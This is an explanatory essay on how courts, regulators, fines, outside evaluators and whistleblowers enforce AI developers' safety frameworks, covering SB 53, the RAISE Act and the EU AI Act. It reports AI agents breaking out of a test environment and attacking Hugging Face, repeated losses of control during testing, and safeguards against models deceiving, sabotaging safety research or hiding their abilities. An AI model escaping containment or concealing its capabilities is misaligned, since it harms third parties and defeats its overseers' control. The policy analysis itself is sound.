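| Allow a miss rate above 3% | Not applicable | Nobody can agree to it | Never |

The drawback of the last row is that if a new illness pushed every version above 3%, dispatchers would have to work without the software even if they missed more calls than it did. The company should therefore measure how many calls dispatchers miss on their own before setting the ceiling. If they miss 6%, a ceiling of 3% is too low. The company doesn't need a fast way to loosen the rule itself, because it already has a 72-hour emergency override for faults that can't wait 90 days.

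## Courts, regulators and outside evaluators as enforcers

The dispatch company can write a careful procedure for loosening its 2% limit and then ignore it. The doctor and the charity, whose consent the procedure requires, can object, but they need a court or a regulator to act on their complaint.

The law can turn a promise into a duty. If the company's contract with the ambulance service includes the limit, the service can sue over a breach. If the company advertises the limit while planning to break it, consumer-protection law may treat the advertisement as deceptive, even though the company has no contract with the public. A statute can also require a company to write its own safety rules and penalise it for breaking them. California did this for frontier developers with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026.

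### Laws that hold developers to their own rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and the security of its model weights. But SB 53 does not set the thresholds or require any particular test, so if a developer publishes a weak rule, the duty to comply with it requires little.

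Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could loosen a rule on 1 June, release a model on 2 June and publish the change and its justification on 30 June. SB 53 does not specify which version binds the developer in the meantime, though the state could argue that the old version does, because it is still the published one.

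California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about following their frameworks. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a developer and a federal agency could agree on terms that override it.

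New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of California's SB 53. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) lists the differences. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and that period can start once the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. Repeat violations can cost $3 million. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), a new state office can also write detailed rules, which might eventually make it harder for developers to get away with vague frameworks.

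Neither law requires an outsider to check compliance. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but legislators dropped that requirement. Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026 that does require an independent audit every year, KPMG reports.

The European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose models is more demanding about what a framework contains. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary, a developer that signs the code must define measurable levels of risk, add safety margins and go ahead only when the risk is acceptable under the developer's own criteria. It must also give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it. At least once a year, it must review whether it has followed the framework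 and explain any failure. Developers may comply with the EU AI Act in other ways, but the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's underlying duties since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

None of these rules covers the dispatch company, whose model is far too small. The EU AI Act's provisions on high-risk uses will require it to manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, write technical documentation, keep logs, allow for human oversight and report serious incidents. The company must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act does not set the figure, so the company could declare a miss rate of 2% or a more cautious 5%. No outside body has to approve a dispatch system, because the company checks its own compliance and signs a declaration. The GW Regulatory Studies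 Center contrasts this reliance on the manufacturer's own declaration with mandatory independent assessment.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses such as dispatch, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. That was a reasonable ground for delay, but the dispatch company can operate for another sixteen months without these duties.

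### Whether the fines are large enough

A fine deters a breach only if it exceeds the gain from the breach divided by the chance of having to pay. The EU fine for general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the chance of paying is 0.3, as in the earlier examples, the maximum fine deters only breaches worth less than 0.9% of turnover or €4.5 million, whichever is higher.

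| Law | Highest fine | Largest gain it deters |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $300,000 |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $900,000 |
| RAISE Act before its amendment, repeat violation | $30 million | $9 million |
| EU AI Act, developer with a turnover of €10 billion | €300 million | €90 million |

The smallest developers covered by SB 53's main duties have about $500 million in annual revenue, so they take in $1 million about every eighteen hours. Even if the attorney general caught every breach, a single $1 million fine would not outweigh a day's delay to an important product. New York's original fines would have come closer, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the state cut them by 90%.

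The total could be much higher if a court counts many separate violations. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so the attorney general might argue that a developer commits a new one each day it leaves a non-compliant model on sale. Thirty days would then cost up to $30 million. A developer could also lose customers after a public finding that it broke its safety rules, though nobody can reliably estimate that loss in advance.

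The EU's turnover-based limit makes its fines serious for large developers, but fines for small companies are capped at the lower of that limit and a fixed amount. If the dispatch company has a turnover of €40 million, the most it can pay for breaching its high-risk duties is €1.2 million. A 0.3 chance of paying that would not stop it from releasing a failing version worth $10 million. The possible loss of its own $34 million deposit would be a much stronger deterrent.

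### Two readings of one safeguard rule

OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said it was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that the framework required to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

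The Midas Project interprets a High rating in cybersecurity as enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI's interpretation also requires long-range autonomy, meaning that the model can work on its own for extended periods. The two interpretations lead to different results for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI described as having strong hacking skills and little autonomy.

OpenAI said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had clarified its intent in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

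The parties also disagreed about the facts. OpenAI admitted it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and concluded that the model lacked the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Six months later, OpenAI applied stricter controls to Astra because it could not rule out a dangerous capability. If it had treated autonomy the same way in February, the safeguards might have applied even on its own reading.

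OpenAI may well have meant the narrower rule all along. But outsiders could rely only on the published text, and OpenAI issued the clarification at the same time as the model it exempted.

Sincerity may not be a complete legal defence for OpenAI. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith, but that exception does not cover breaking the framework itself. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have breached its duty while honestly believing it had complied, though the court would probably consider that belief when setting the fine. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and they could treat safety frameworks the same way, but no court has yet settled the point.

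### What the attorney general did next

In February, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has since announced no separate case over GPT-5.3-Codex. Its public action has been about the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. For example, the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and stolen data causes neither. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an executive who warned that stricter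 rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but accepted that the rules might still be necessary. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in October the White House ordered frontier developers to immediately disclose any known incidents involving rogue AI.

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in August, and his office served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). He sued in November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

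The complaint uses OpenAI's own assurances against it. It alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, then broke its internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but withheld details of the full set of incidents. The Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI* reports that OpenAI disputes the claims and points to its technical reports, notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on the claims.

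General consumer law can carry larger penalties than SB 53 because courts may find many violations in one course of conduct. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida, in a separate case, is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted 1,000 misled customers as 1,000 violations, the maximum would be $10 million. But the attorney general still has to learn what happened, and California's dispute over the subpoenas shows how much that depends on the company's own records.

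### Whether penalties make promises vaguer

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer is considering a promise to test its models every three months, and it expects a 5% chance each year of finishing a test late through bad luck. If every late test brought a $1 million fine, the promise would cost an average of $50,000 a year, while a promise to "test regularly" would cost almost nothing.

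A sum of $50,000 is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue, so SB 53's low cap limits this side effect as well as the deterrent. If California raised the cap to $100 million, the same promise could cost $5 million a year, and the company's lawyers would examine the wording much more carefully.

There is little evidence that this is already happening. Ambiguity gave OpenAI a defence in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, but that does not show that anyone wrote the rule vaguely on purpose. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties (OpenAI, 2026). It kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its approach, including internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI may have done this to keep ambitious promises away from regulators, or may simply have found it convenient to address two sets of rules in one document.

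Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, which also fits the theory. But the company had other reasons, and it had been loosening parts of its policy since 2024, before the law existed. A better test would compare, before and after January 2026, how often commitments like the ones Zhu traced lost a number or a deadline.

Legislators can reduce the incentive to write vague frameworks by specifying part of the content themselves. If every framework had to state a test, a threshold and a date, a company could not escape a fine by leaving them out. Legislators could also impose strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. Kahn compares this to the rule in many places that a tiger's owner is responsible for anyone it hurts. Vague wording would then not protect a company whose system had injured someone. However,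 Kahn warns that strict liability might not work and could discourage open-source AI.

### Promises to the White House

Companies also make vague promises when nobody can fine them. In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and research into social risks. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well the companies kept these commitments.

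The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using phrases from the original text. One question was whether a company limited access to model weights to the staff who needed it. They then searched, partly with an AI search tool, for documents that each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. For each question, a company scored one point if its documents showed that it had done what the question described, and zero otherwise, for a total of 480 scores.

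| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average score | 52% |
| Highest score (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Lowest score (Apple) | 13% |
| Average for securing model weights | 17% |
| Companies scoring zero for securing model weights | 11 of 16 |

A zero does not prove that a company broke a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. Some of the companies mostly don't build models, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applied to them. A high score does not prove that the commitments changed a company's behavior either, because the company might have done the same things without promising anything.

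The study is therefore better evidence of what outsiders could see than of what companies did. Wang and colleagues found the commitments often too vague to judge, and recommended that future ones name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also wanted companies to report on each commitment, for instance after six months. SB 53 requires some of this reporting, but developers write their own reports, which an observer inside the company could check.

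### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

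OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Access like this could reveal much that a published framework does not. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing. An evaluator who can read internal records and talk to engineers could check whether that monitoring works.

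Anthropic's and OpenAI's outside evaluators are less independent than bank examiners, who work for the government and whom a bank cannot refuse entry. The two companies chose their evaluators, and no law requires them to invite the same ones back after a harsh report. Neither company's arrangement would get the top mark for independence on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

Readers of a redacted report also cannot tell whether the redactions hide passwords or evidence of a broken commitment. The evaluator could publish a hash of the full report before the developer sees it, and give the full text to a regulator. The regulator could then confirm that nobody had altered the findings and judge whether each redaction was necessary.

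Publication delays also need a limit, because a report on a failed test is much less useful if it appears two months after the model's release. The European code requires that evaluators who test models in good faith be free to publish within 30 business days, unless a serious systemic risk justifies a longer wait.

### Employees who report a breach

Evaluators depend heavily on employees, who know which records to ask for. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

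OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how that communication was done. In a letter, the three wrote they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

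Outsiders cannot tell which of these accounts is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's policies allowed. A company has to protect some secrets even from a friendly evaluator. But the dismissals could make other employees more cautious either way.

Fear of dismissal would make breaches harder to detect. Suppose ten engineers know that a developer has broken its framework, and each independently has a 10% chance of telling an evaluator. The chance that at least one tells is 65%. If fear of dismissal cuts each engineer's chance to 3%, the chance that at least one tells falls to 26%. The penalty needed to deter a breach worth $10 million to the developer then rises from about $15 million to $38 million.

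SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they do not have to be right. The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

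If a dispute reaches court, the employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. Shifting the burden helps employees, who rarely have access to the records that would reveal a manager's motives.

California's whistleblower section does not list outside evaluators among those to whom staff may report. An engineer who tells the attorney general that a developer has broken its framework is protected, but one who tells METR may not be, even if the developer invited METR in. California could close this gap by adding evaluators who work under a formal agreement with the developer. New York's gap is wider because the final RAISE Act left out whistleblower protection altogether, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute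 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes.

In August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in fourteen other states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. They demanded that nobody at the company face retaliation for whistleblowing, and warned that courts could punish OpenAI if it failed to preserve relevant documents.

The dispatch company can offer whistleblowers more protection than the law requires. Its employment contracts could allow staff to report a suspected breach of any of its four promises to the hospital doctor or the patients' charity, and could promise two years' pay to anyone the company dismisses for doing so. An engineer who saw someone raise the threshold for the top urgency band without approval would then know whom to tell and would face less financial risk in telling them.
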